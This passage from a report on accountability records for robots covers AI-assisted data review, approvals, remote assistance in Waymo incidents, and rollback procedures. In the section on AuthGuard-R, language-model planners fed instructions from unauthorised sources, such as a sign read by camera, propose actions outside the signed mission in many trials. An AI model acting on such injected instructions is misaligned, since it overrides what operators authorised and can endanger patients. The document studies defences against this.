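The ticket is advisory. An operator has to confirm a release, and the laboratory's own tools carry it out. The paper lists no ticket field for the source of the approver's authority, the site, an expiry date or a revocation. These omissions are reasonable for a tool that helps laboratories improve policies, but a hospital that kept only the ticket would have a good account of why the policy seemed ready and little record of who had allowed it onto the ward.

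### When software prepares the evidence

The researchers tested the review and admission steps on 500 attempts at 25 tasks. Two human experts labelled every attempt independently, agreeing on 98.0%, and then resolved their disagreements. The system sent 482 attempts (96.4%) to the same place as the experts did. The same AI model, used on sampled video frames without the rest of the system, matched the experts on 79.6%.

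The more worrying errors are bad attempts that enter the training set. The system admitted four of the 194 attempts that the experts had rejected, or 2.1%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.6% and 5%. A developer who collected 10,000 attempts, with the same share of bad attempts and the same error rate, would train on about 80 that an expert would have rejected.

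Human review was not set up to catch those four bad attempts, because people inspected only the 74 attempts that the system had flagged as uncertain. They changed 18 of those decisions. The four were among the 296 attempts that the system classified with confidence and put in the training set without human review.

Even a careful check by a person may not help if the software also chose what to show them. In one false acceptance, a stack of cubes looked stable in the final camera view, but an object slid out of place after the robot let go, and the evidence from after that point was missing. A person seeing the same view would probably have accepted the attempt too.

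There is still a fair case for using the system. Operators spent 9.4 minutes reviewing each batch of 30 attempts, down from 59.2 minutes by hand. Policies trained on the system's selections succeeded in 92.7% of trials, against 93.1% for policies trained on experts' selections. Tired people reviewing attempts by hand with spreadsheets also make mistakes, and often leave a worse record of them. But rare, dangerous failures barely change an average success rate, and operators spent less than 19 seconds on each attempt on average. A signature after that kind of review should not mean the same as one from somebody who watched every video.

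The test also measured decisions about training data, not release, so the 96.4% figure does not show how often a "deploy" recommendation is right. *RoboLineage* states that the dataset locks and deployment tickets were not tested separately.

An approval record should keep the software's recommendation separate from the person's decision, and show which items the person opened and which model prepared them. On a smaller set of 200 attempts, the system admitted 2% of rejected attempts with the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 6% with an open model running on local hardware. If the record doesn't name the model, two tickets could look identical even though the evidence behind one has three times the rate of these errors.

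### An approval by an automated pipeline

Some developers may let software release a policy without a person approving each release. Part 11 defines an electronic signature as one that an individual executes, adopts or authorises, so a pipeline cannot be the signer, but a person can sign the rule that the pipeline applies. The record should then contain the rule, its version, the name of the person who approved it and the test results that satisfied it.

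The developer should keep the test records of versions that fail as well as those of the version released. Suppose a developer releases any version that succeeds in at least 95 of 100 trials. A policy with a true success rate of 90% has about a 6% chance of passing by luck. If the developer trains and tests a new version of that quality every night, the chance that at least one passes within 30 nights is about 83%. The released version's record would show a genuine score of 95 or more, but only the failed versions' records would show that the developer had repeated the test with new versions until one passed.

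### A shared account

Six people on a ward might share a login called "robot-admin". If that account approved a new task, the record shows only that someone with the password approved it. The staff rota might narrow the possibilities to two people, but the investigator should not enter the more likely name as fact.

Sharing a login also hides whether the approval was valid. If only two of the six had the power to approve tasks, nobody can tell from the login whether one of them did it. eCFR's *General requirements* rules out shared signatures for records under Part 11 by requiring that each electronic signature belong to one individual and never be reassigned. Unless the signature uses biometrics, Part 11 also requires at least two components, such as an identification code and a password. Hospitals could reasonably apply the same rules to robot approvals, but not to the emergency stop, which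 should never need a password.

### A skill learned after approval

Suppose a manager approves a robot for release on 3 March. On 10 March it learns to push doors open with its tray, and on 12 March a door hits a visitor. Because a new skill changes the configuration hash, the release approval does not cover that skill unless the approver agreed in advance to let the robot learn.

An approver can authorise skills the robot has not yet learned by setting limits like those in Qin and colleagues' boundary contract. The record then needs the limits, the date the robot acquired the skill and the result of whatever check it passed. If the permission was only "may learn", rather than "may learn new ways to open doors", an investigator could probably show that the skill was authorised, but not that anyone had thought about doors.

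### An integrator who changes the robot

An integrator is a firm that adapts a robot and installs it for a customer. Its changes can end the manufacturer's responsibility for the robot as it now stands and make the integrator responsible instead. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* explains that the EU's older directive gave little guidance on which changes required a new CE mark, so integrators and others had to judge for themselves. The Machinery Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a change that meets all of these tests:

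- Somebody makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

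Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the machine, or for the affected part of a larger assembly. They must assess its conformity, declare on their "sole responsibility" that it complies, and keep the technical documentation and declaration for at least ten years. Private owners who modify their machines for their own use are exempt.

The last test is the hardest to apply to a learned policy. Suppose two contractors reprogram the same model of humanoid to perform spin kicks in museums, a use its manufacturer never planned. One installs a light beam that stops the robot when a visitor crosses it, which requires altering the safety controller and so looks like a substantial modification. The other hangs a rope around the stage, leaves the controller unchanged and concludes that the original declaration still applies. The second robot is probably more dangerous,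 but its contractor can more easily argue that they don't have to take on the manufacturer's duties.

That argument might fail. The definition depends on what the change requires, not on what the contractor chose to install, so an authority could decide that a rope was never enough. It could also find that a robot kicking on one leg needs extra measures for stability. The consultancy IBF Solutions reported that the European Commission planned to publish its guide to the Regulation in the fourth quarter of 2026 and had so far released only draft chapters.

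Whether a change is a substantial modification depends as much on the manufacturer's plans as on the contractor's work. If the manufacturer had foreseen that customers would load their own policies, loading one might not be a substantial modification. The same applies to skills that a robot learns by itself, if the manufacturer designed it to learn them. An incident record should therefore include the manufacturer's statement of permitted changes, the integrator's list of actual changes and the risk assessment that compares them. If the record says only "substantial modification: no", readers can't check the integrator's conclusion.

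Whether the contractor counts as the manufacturer can also depend on its place in the supply chain. An importer or distributor that modifies a product already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations if the change "might" affect the product's compliance, a much lower threshold than the one for other parties. A distributor that loads a kicking routine before selling the robot could become its legal manufacturer, while a contractor that loads the same routine after the sale might not. The record should show who made the change and whether they were selling the robot or working on one that the museum already owned.

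## Authority exercised while the robot is operating

Run-time authority is the power a person or system exercises over a robot while it operates. A standing approval can show that a hospital robot was allowed to carry soup on a ward, but not who told it to turn left at 14:02 or who could have stopped it.

| Form | What happens | Example with a hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Command | A person tells the robot to do something | A nurse sends it to bed 4 |
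| Confirmation | The robot proposes an action and a person agrees | It asks whether it may squeeze past a trolley, and a nurse presses "yes" |
| Factual answer | A person reports a fact, and the robot's software decides what to do | A porter reports that a door is unlocked |
| Remote assistance | A distant person gives information or advice while the robot keeps moving itself | A support agent suggests another corridor |
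| Teleoperation | A distant person commands the motion directly | An engineer steers it out of a lift with a joystick |
| Override | A person or safety system stops or replaces what the robot was doing | A visitor presses the emergency stop |
| Failure to intervene | Someone who could and should have stopped the robot does not | A supervisor watches it roll towards a patient |

These forms can overlap. A remote assistant might give a factual answer, confirm a plan or send something close to a command. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that remote assistance later directed the car to move to the kerb. The record should include what the person sent, because a reader who sees only "remote assistance" can't tell whether the person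 gave that instruction or answered a question about the colour of a traffic light.

A failure to intervene is hard to record because it may leave no trace in the robot's log. The record has to show who was supervising, what they could see, and what controls and how much time they had. Suppose a warning appears on a supervisor's screen one second before a collision. If a stop signal takes 0.2 seconds to reach the robot and the robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the supervisor has 0.3 seconds to notice the warning and press the button. Few people could do that, so the lack of time would explain the collision better than inattention would.

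### The school bus in Austin

Waymo employs remote assistants to help its cars in situations that are difficult for the software. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that they respond to specific requests and do not directly control the cars.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while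 the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop. There was no crash.

The account gives no times for the car's question or the agent's answer, so part of the sequence is unclear. Three vehicles passed the bus after the Waymo car stopped, and a fourth passed before the agent answered. Shepardson writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question. That is plausible, but the Board does not give a reason for the question. If Shepardson is right, other drivers' violations may have lowered the software's confidence in a correct reading, and an investigator would have to start with events before the agent's mistake.

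The Board has not yet named a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so a final report may not appear until early 2027. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), therefore overstates the evidence.

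Waymo did not explain the agent's answer in its replies. The company told a local television station that it appreciated the Board's work and would remain a "committed and collaborative party" to the investigation, according to School Bus Fleet. It was also working with the school district on tests to understand the lighting patterns of stop arms. Before the Board published its account, Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident the cars performed better around school buses than human drivers did.

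The agent's mistake is unlikely to explain the wider pattern of illegal passes. Texas officials had counted at least 19 before Waymo announced a recall in December 2025 to update the software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had fixed every affected car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If Waymo's records show which cars asked a person before passing a bus, investigators can separate cases where a wrong answer contributed from cases where the software acted alone.

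### Whether the answer authorised the car to pass

The agent's answer arguably gave the car permission to go. The car had stopped, and it drove on after the agent answered "No" to a question about the bus. If the agent knew that "No" would release the car, answering the question was in practice deciding whether the car should go. If such answers didn't count as permission, a company could avoid ever recording a human permission by phrasing every request as a question about facts.

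The argument against treating the agent's answer as an exercise of authority is that it reported a fact, apparently wrongly, and did not tell the car to move. Testimony submitted to the Oregon Legislature quotes a 2024 Waymo blog post, which says the agents provide extra information about the car's surroundings and the software does not rely solely on them. By that description, the software decided to drive, using the answer as one of its inputs.

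A false answer can also help cause a movement without authorising it. Suppose a lorry driver asks a passer-by whether anyone is behind the lorry, and the passer-by wrongly says no. If the driver reverses into somebody, the answer contributed to the accident, but the passer-by had no authority to permit the movement.

The public evidence favours treating the "No" as a factual answer, because the prompt was a factual question and Waymo describes the agents' role as advisory. That conclusion would change if the software always drove on after a "No" and Waymo had trained its agents to expect this, because the answer would then have worked as a confirmation, however the prompt was worded. The Board's preliminary account does not describe the software's rule for handling a "No" or the agents' training.

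Even an explicit instruction to go would not have made the pass lawful, because a Waymo agent cannot waive Texas traffic law. It would only have shown that someone working for the company ordered the movement.

### What the record must hold to decide

| Item | What to keep | What it could settle in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Exact words, the answers on offer, time sent | Whether the agent could say "I can't tell" |
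| Agent's view | The images shown, their resolution, whether still or live | Whether the lights and stop arms were visible on the screen |
| Delay | Age of the images, and the times when the question appeared, the agent answered, the answer arrived and the car moved | Whether the answer was out of date |
| Answer | Exact content, with any correction | Whether the agent tried to take it back |
| Agent's role | Identity, training, powers, number of cars handled at once | Whether the agent could release the car and knew that "No" might do so |
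| Rule | Configuration hash, and how the software combined the answer with its own sensor data | Whether "No" was enough by itself to make the car move |

The Board has published the prompt, the answer and the agent's location. The prompt combined two questions, so "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Separate questions would have shown which mistake the agent made.

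The agent's view matters because a flashing light is dark part of the time. If the light is on for half of each cycle, a single still image has an even chance of capturing it while it is dark. The stop arms should still have been visible, unless the image was too small or something blocked the view.

Cameras on the bus recorded the car's movement, which can reveal a violation, but only the company can preserve a record of what its agent saw on screen. Koopman says in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the reports come mainly from Austin because its buses carry automated enforcement cameras.

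The rule may be the hardest item to obtain. If a learned model combined the answer with the camera images, there may be no line of code that links "No" to driving on. An investigator could instead replay the moment with the answer set to "No", then to "Yes", and then with no answer, keeping everything else the same. If the car moves off in all three replays, the answer made no difference. If it moves off only after "No", the answer was decisive. The replay only has to show whether the car starts to move, so it avoids most of the difficulty of simulating what would have happened afterwards.

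### Signed missions in AuthGuard-R

A robot can also record the source and authority of each instruction as it arrives. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a system for robots whose task planner is a language model. The planner may suggest how to do a job, but it cannot change what the operator authorised.

1. **Mission.** Software turns the operator's request into a structured mission, which the operator checks and signs. It names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, the numerical limits, any conditions and the expiry time.
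2. **Proposal.** The planner proposes an action. The software converts it into a standard form and labels each value with its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, a camera or the planner itself.
3. **Mission check.** A gate checks whether the mission is still active and whether it allows this action in the robot's current state. A mission that somebody has completed or revoked no longer authorises anything.
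4. **Approvals.** Ordinary actions need one person's approval, and riskier ones need two or more. Each approval should apply only to one version of the mission and a defined action.
5. **Safety check.** A separate gate checks physical safety. The robot acts only if both gates accept.

In the paper's notation, Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions that mission M allows in state s at time t. An action a is authorised if

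a ∈ Π_M(s, t)

The state matters because picking up a package may be allowed before delivery but not after it. For each decision, the gate computes a log entry:

L_i = H(L_{i−1} ‖ mission identifier ‖ i ‖ a_i ‖ s_i ‖ t_i ‖ d_i ‖ e_i)

H is a hash function, ‖ joins the items, and d_i is the decision. The last item, e_i, is a hash of the evidence, which includes the mission version, the source labels, the reason for the decision and the safety gate's result. Each entry depends on the one before, so changing an old entry changes all the later hashes. The robot also has to store the evidence itself.

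Chepuri and Srivastava describe a log entry for every acceptance, rejection and request for further approval, but in their published algorithm a rejection ends the procedure before the step that writes the entry. A developer who copied the algorithm literally would have no record of rejections, and an investigator might be unable to tell why a robot had stopped in a doorway.

Chepuri and Srivastava tested the gate with two language models as planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. In 240 trials, a source with no authority to change the signed mission gave the planner information that conflicted with it. The planners proposed actions outside the mission in 109 trials (Claude in 23 of its 120 and Qwen in 86 of its 120), and the gate rejected them all. In a separate test with 18 actions written by hand, the gate rejected all 11 unauthorised actions and accepted all seven legitimate ones,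 while a safety check alone accepted all 18.

The results support keeping authorisation outside the planner, but they are preliminary. The tests used symbolic actions that no robot or simulator carried out. They also included only seven legitimate actions, too few to show that the gate rarely blocks such actions. A gate that wrongly rejected a third of legitimate actions would still accept all seven about 6% of the time.

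In one early failure, the researchers meant to let the robot return to base only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but the encoded mission omitted that condition. The gate therefore accepted a return to base that they had not meant to allow. When they added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. An "accept" entry in the first run's log would have been accurate, but it would have reflected the encoded mission rather than the researchers' intent. AuthGuard-R's design stores the operator's original sentence with the structured mission, so an investigator could find this kind of mismatch.

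The source labels would need an addition to describe the Austin case. They include an operator and a supervisor, who can authorise actions, and sensors, which report facts. No label clearly fits a person who may report facts but may not change the mission. Labelling the Novi agent an "operator" would overstate the agent's authority, and labelling the agent's answer as sensor data would hide that it came from a person.

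### An instruction on a sign

Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a robot taking medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera reads a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, but the operator signed a mission to Station 101, so the robot should stop, ask, or wait for a newly signed mission.

Suppose a robot without such a gate goes to Station 103 and a patient there takes the wrong medicine. A log containing only "destination: 103" would make it look as though staff had ordered the change. If the log gives the source as "text read by camera" and includes the image, the investigator can see that no authorised person changed the destination and find out who put up the notice.

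A driverless car has to obey a police officer's hand signals, so some of what its camera sees is an instruction. On 8 May 2026, officers directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the company's recall filing, reports that crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. The recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

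The officer had not told the car to go, so the instruction to stop should still have applied. A record of an instruction needs its start time, its end time and the reason it ended, such as "released by officer" or "lost from view". If the log of the May crash contained only "stop" followed by movement, an investigator could not tell whether the software had ignored the officer or had treated the instruction as finished.

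### Two people commanding at once

Suppose a remote operator is driving a delivery robot along a ward when a nurse beside it presses "stop" on a tablet. The robot obeys whichever command arrived last.

| Sender | Command | Sent | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Forward | 14:02:10.0 | 14:02:10.1 |
| Remote operator | Forward | 14:02:10.2 | 14:02:10.6 |
| Nurse | Stop | 14:02:10.3 | 14:02:10.4 |

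The robot begins to stop at 10.4 seconds past the minute, moves forward again at 10.6 and hits a visitor. The sending times show that the operator sent the last "forward" before the nurse pressed "stop", and that the network delivered it late. If the record held only arrival times, the operator would appear to have overruled the nurse. The main fault is the rule that the robot obeys whichever command arrives last. A safer rule would keep the robot stopped until somebody deliberately released it.

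The record should therefore include every command, even those the robot ignored, with its sender and both times. It should also include the rule for choosing between commands and the measured difference between the senders' clocks. The operator's second command and the nurse's were only 0.1 seconds apart, so a larger error in either clock could reverse their recorded order.

### A handover in mid-motion

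An operator may take over a robot that is already moving. If the robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 1.5 seconds and about 1.1 metres to stop. If it hits someone half a second after the handover, the new operator could not have stopped it in time, even by braking at once.

A learned policy may have already generated several seconds of movement when a person takes over. A chunk of 100 actions, carried out at 30 actions a second, lasts 3.3 seconds. If the robot finishes the chunk after the handover, it is still carrying out the policy's actions even though the person has control. The record should show whether the handover cancelled the remaining actions.

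The times of each handover also need care, as in this example:

| Holder of control | Start | End | Reason for ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 10:00:00.0 | 10:04:12.0 | Asked for help |
| Remote operator | 10:04:12.4 | 10:05:30.0 | Handed back |
| Learned policy | 10:05:29.8 | 10:09:00.0 | Task finished |

Nobody held control for 0.4 seconds after the policy requested help. A robot moving at 1 metre a second would travel 40 centimetres in that time. At the second handover, the operator and the policy both held control for 0.2 seconds. If the log contained only start times, an investigator would assume that each holder kept control until the next one took over, and would miss both the gap and the overlap.

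The record should mark the start of a person's authority as the moment the robot begins accepting their commands, because an operator who has received a request for help may not yet be able to move the robot. It should give separate start and end times for supervisors who can only stop the robot, so that nobody blames them for failing to intervene after their shift ended.

Control may also pass to someone the company did not expect. In the shooting incident that Axios describes, a local police officer got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way. A log entry of "manual" would show that a person was driving, but not that the driver was a police officer rather than a Waymo employee.

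### An action nobody specifically approved

Suppose a ward manager has approved a robot to carry linen. A walking frame blocks the corridor, the robot pushes it aside, and the frame's owner reaches for it and falls. Nobody approved pushing the frame. The incident record needs an explicit entry for "no approval given", because an empty approval field could mean either that nobody gave approval or that the system lost it.

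| Value | Meaning | What the investigator should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Specific approval | A named person approved this action | Check what they saw and whether they had the power to approve it |
| No specific approval | The approval log is complete for this period, and nobody approved this action in particular | Check whether a standing approval covered it |
| Unknown | The evidence is missing or contradictory | Look for lost messages, other logs and witnesses |

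An entry of "no specific approval" does not imply wrongdoing, because no person could approve each of the 864,000 actions that a robot issues in eight hours at 30 actions a second. The robot can enter this value once for a whole task and add an entry when somebody approves a particular action. A separate field should identify the standing approval the robot was working under, so that an investigator can check, for example, whether permission to carry linen included permission to move things out of the way.

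The investigator should enter "no specific approval" only after checking that the approval log was working throughout the period. If the tablet that nurses use for confirmations was offline for ten minutes around the accident, the correct value is "unknown".

On the public evidence, the value for the Austin car should also be "unknown" until investigators establish what the software did with the agent's "No" and what the agent knew about its effect, although the "No" looks more like a factual answer than a permission. The value for the kick in Urumqi should be "unknown" too, because the public evidence does not show whether a person chose it or a stored routine produced it.

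## Whether an update or rollback was in progress

A rollback returns a robot to an earlier version of its software. A robot's rollback state is whether a rollback is available, has been ordered, is under way, is complete or has failed. Investigators need to know this because a robot in the middle of a change may be running the old version, the new one or a mixture of the two, and its approvals may cover only one of these.

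### Rollback, recall and other responses to a fault

In November 2025 Airbus told airlines to deal with a fault in many of their A320-family jets. Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025) called this demand a recall and reported that airlines would restore an earlier software version on about two-thirds of the affected jets. The rollback was how airlines met the recall on those jets, whereas Waymo met its recalls over school buses and police signals by installing newer software.

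| Event | What it does | What the robot runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Halts the movement | The same version, once somebody restarts it |
| Recall | Requires owners to have a fault dealt with | The same version, until somebody applies the remedy |
| Revoked approval | Ends permission to operate | The same version, now without permission |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | The earlier version |
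| Corrective new version | Installs a later version meant to remove the fault | A version with little or no history in service |

A robot may be stopped, lose its approval and be rolled back at different times on the same morning. Suppose a hospital robot traps a nurse's hand at 10:00 and she presses the emergency stop. The manager revokes the robot's approval at 10:20. At 10:40 a porter restarts it to clear the corridor, and it hits a visitor. The developer doesn't order a rollback until 11:00. A record containing only "withdrawn from service, 10:00" would not show that the robot was running the same version when it hit the visitor as when it trapped the nurse's hand.

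### What to record about the change

| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Previous version | Configuration hash before the change |
| Target version | Configuration hash the robot should have after it |
| Trigger | The fault, complaint, test result or rule that prompted the change |
| Who ordered it | The person, or the automatic rule and whoever approved that rule |
| Start and end times | When somebody gave the order, when the robot received it, and when the switch began and ended |
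| Result on each robot | Not started, under way, complete, failed or out of contact |
| Proof of what ran afterwards | A hash of the files the robot has loaded, with the time of the reading |

The same fields work for an ordinary update. For a rollback, the target should match a configuration the robot has run before, but this is easy to get wrong. Suppose an update from version 7 to version 8 also recalibrates the cameras, and the rollback restores only the weights. The robot then runs version 7's weights with version 8's calibration, a combination that may be untested. Comparing its configuration hash with the one recorded before the update would reveal the mismatch.

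Incident records should state what triggered a rollback and who ordered it, because an entry that says only "rolled back" does not show whether the newer version was dangerous. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* reported that operators were refusing to use Boeing's latest flight management software. On 2 October, a panel at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, found that a 737 Max software fault, apparently the same one, was "not a safety concern", according to Bloomberg's *Boeing 737 Max Glitch Found Not to Be Safety Issue by FAA* (2026). In the Airbus case, however, regulators ordered the rollback because they feared structural damage in flight.

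### How Airbus jets returned to earlier software

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down while cruising at 35,000 feet. The plane lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), which reproduces the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account. A notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, reports that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pitch-down probably happened as control switched between the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers, which help control pitch and roll.

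These computers do not run a learned policy. Their software is conventional, and the case is useful here only for its records.

On 28 November Airbus sent airlines its *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025). In it, Airbus identified a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of the computer, ELAC B, when running software standard L104, and called for "reversion" to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this compulsory the same day. In its account published two months later, the Board still described the computer's software design only as a possible contributing factor. The rollback was a precaution, so an investigator could not treat it as a finding about the cause.

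EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) applied to every A319, A320 and A321, but only some needed work. Group 1 aircraft had an affected computer and matched one of the configurations that Airbus's alert defined by modification number. For example, an A320 with the older type of engine matched only if it had L104 and either upturned wingtips or a particular function for reducing loads on the wing. An airline with good records could therefore look up which aircraft were affected before sending a technician to any.

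FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 (27%) of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft it covered were in Group 1. The first counts were less certain. According to Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320*, American Airlines initially identified about 340 of its 480 aircraft but expected the true number to be lower.

To confirm which software was on board, technicians read part numbers:

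| Type of computer | Part number with L104 | Part number with L103+ |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts new software by data loading | 3945129118 | 3945129117 |
| Does not | 3945128224 | 3945128223 |

On aircraft that allowed data loading, the technician read the part number on both computers, loaded L103+ onto one, checked that computer's software part number, and then did the same with the other. On other aircraft, the technician replaced both computers. The check after loading is the step most worth copying for robots, because an upload tool can show a success message when the old software is still there. Checking each computer separately also matters, because an aircraft with L103+ on one and L104 on the other would be only half rolled back.

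Airbus's alert made the installation steps compulsory under the directive, but not the step asking airlines to report completion within a week. Airbus (2025) could still announce on 1 December that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft had yet to receive the change. That figure describes the fleet well, but an investigator looking at one aircraft would need the part numbers from its two computers.

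In July 2026 EASA replaced the emergency directive with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which puts the part numbers into the legal definitions. It also allows airlines to install any later eligible standard that is not affected, so an airline can now comply by installing a corrective new version or by rolling back. The new directive defines Group 1 by each aircraft's configuration on 29 November 2025. An aircraft repaired the next day therefore stays in the group, and its owner has to know what was installed on 29 November as well as what is installed now.

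The new directive also required changes to the flight manuals of Group 1 aircraft, depending on their configuration. Staff who work with a robot may similarly need new instructions after a rollback, because the earlier version may lack a skill or fix they rely on.

### Canary deployment and the audit-first rule

A canary deployment is a trial of a new version on live equipment for a limited time before full release. It limits how many robots a bad version can affect, but it exposes people near those robots to a version that has not yet passed its trial. A short trial is also likely to miss rare faults. Suppose a robot picks up an object every ten seconds and the new version drops one in 100. A 30-second trial includes three attempts, so it has only about a 3% chance of revealing the fault.

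During a canary, software has to change the robot's live state (the software and settings it is running) and update the audit trail. It cannot do both at the same instant, so a crash between the two can leave the audit trail inaccurate. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a new version is already live when the program measuring its success rate crashes on a timestamp without a time zone. The deployment software marks the update "failed" but leaves the new version in place. A technician reading the trail would reasonably assume that the robot had gone back to the old version.

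Website operators often accept this kind of disagreement, because a site with half its servers on a new version still works and someone can fix the mismatch later. Qin and colleagues call this approach fail-open and argue that it is wrong for a robot, which might move its arm dangerously in the meantime.

1. **Prepare.** Before the switch, the software saves the identity of the current version, creates a function that can restore it, and sets a deadline for the trial.
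2. **Switch.** The new version goes live on trial.
3. **Measure.** The software checks how often the new version succeeds.
4. **Promote or catch.** If the trial succeeds, the trail receives a "promoted" entry. If an error interrupts the trial, a guard in the software catches it.
5. **Restore.** The guard runs the restoring function.
6. **Record.** Only then does the software write the outcome. It writes "rolled back" if the function finished without an error and "failed" if the function itself raised one.

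The name "audit-first" is confusing because the procedure writes to the trail last. It means that the trail takes priority, so the software tries to make the live state match the trail rather than the reverse. Writing last is sensible because a "rolled back" entry written before the restoration was attempted would be a prediction. A "failed" entry means that the robot may still have the new version and that somebody needs to check it.

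The paper treats the table entry that sets which version to use as the live state. Restoring that entry may not roll back the robot, because a policy already in memory could keep running until something reloads it. Changing a table entry is almost instantaneous, whereas a real update may replace several gigabytes of weights, a prompt and a calibration file one after another. The guard begins only after the switch, so it would not catch a crash halfway through the update. A robot that follows the audit-first rule still needs a hash of what it has actually loaded, the equivalent of Airbus's second reading.

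### The test with 1,200 trials

Qin and colleagues compared their rule with a fail-open version of the same software. They caused failures at 12 points and ran 50 trials of each version at each point. A trial counted as agreement if the latest entry in the trail was a final outcome and matched the live state.

| What failed | Agreement with the audit-first rule | Agreement with fail-open |
|---|---|---|
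| Measuring the new version's success | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| The rollback itself | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Writing the outcome | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Total | 600 of 600 | 200 of 600 |

Much of the gap follows from how the comparison was defined. The fail-open version omits the rollback, so it could not have restored the old version in any trial. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this for the two groups in which that version scored zero. They say the useful finding is that their software reached the intended outcome every time.

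The scoring is harder to defend because it treats the same outcome inconsistently. When the rollback itself failed, both the audit-first rule and fail-open ended with "failed" in the trail and the new version live, and the researchers counted this as agreement. Fail-open ended the other 400 trials the same way, but the researchers counted those as disagreement. If this outcome always counted as agreement, both rules would score 600, and if it never did, audit-first would score 400 and fail-open zero.

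The audit-first rule arguably deserves some credit for its "failed" entry, which includes the rollback error as well as the original one, so an operator can tell that the new version may still be live. But recording a failed rollback does not restore the old version, so the number of successful rollbacks is a clearer result. The audit-first rule restored the old version in 400 of 600 trials, while fail-open restored it in none. In the other 200 audit-first trials, the test had deliberately broken the rollback.

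The 600 trials also provide less evidence than they seem to, because each of the 12 points sends the software down a fixed path, and any correct implementation should give the same result all 50 times. The researchers report a 95% confidence interval of 99.4% to 100%, but this does not mean that at least 99.4% of real failures would end well, since many of those failures may not be among the 12.

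Recovery was quick with the audit-first rule, and the extra step added little time: 95% of trials reached a final outcome within 335 milliseconds, compared with 325 for fail-open. However, the researchers shortened the canary period from its normal 30 seconds to 0.3 seconds and ran everything in a single program.

They did not test what happens when that program stops suddenly. If the operating system kills it, or a collision disconnects the battery, the guard receives no error and never runs. A person would then have to inspect the robot and decide which version it should be running. This is a serious omission for accident records because a robot is especially likely to lose power when something has gone badly wrong.

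The researchers have published their test program, so others can repeat the experiment, but they collected the original results on a closed system. The design behind it had also not completed peer review when *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), written by some of the same researchers, proposed a benchmark for robot oversight.

### An accident during the canary

Suppose a hospital robot running version 7 of its policy switches to version 8 for a canary trial of up to 30 seconds. Qin and colleagues' specification adds no entry to the audit trail between the switch and the end of the trial.

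| Time | What happens | Entry in the trail |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:00 | Version 8 passes an earlier test | "Shadow passed" |
| 10:15:00 | Robot switches to version 8 | None |
| 10:15:12 | Its arm hits a nurse's hand | None |
| 10:15:20 | An error ends the trial and the guard restores version 7 | "Rolled back" from 8 to 7 |

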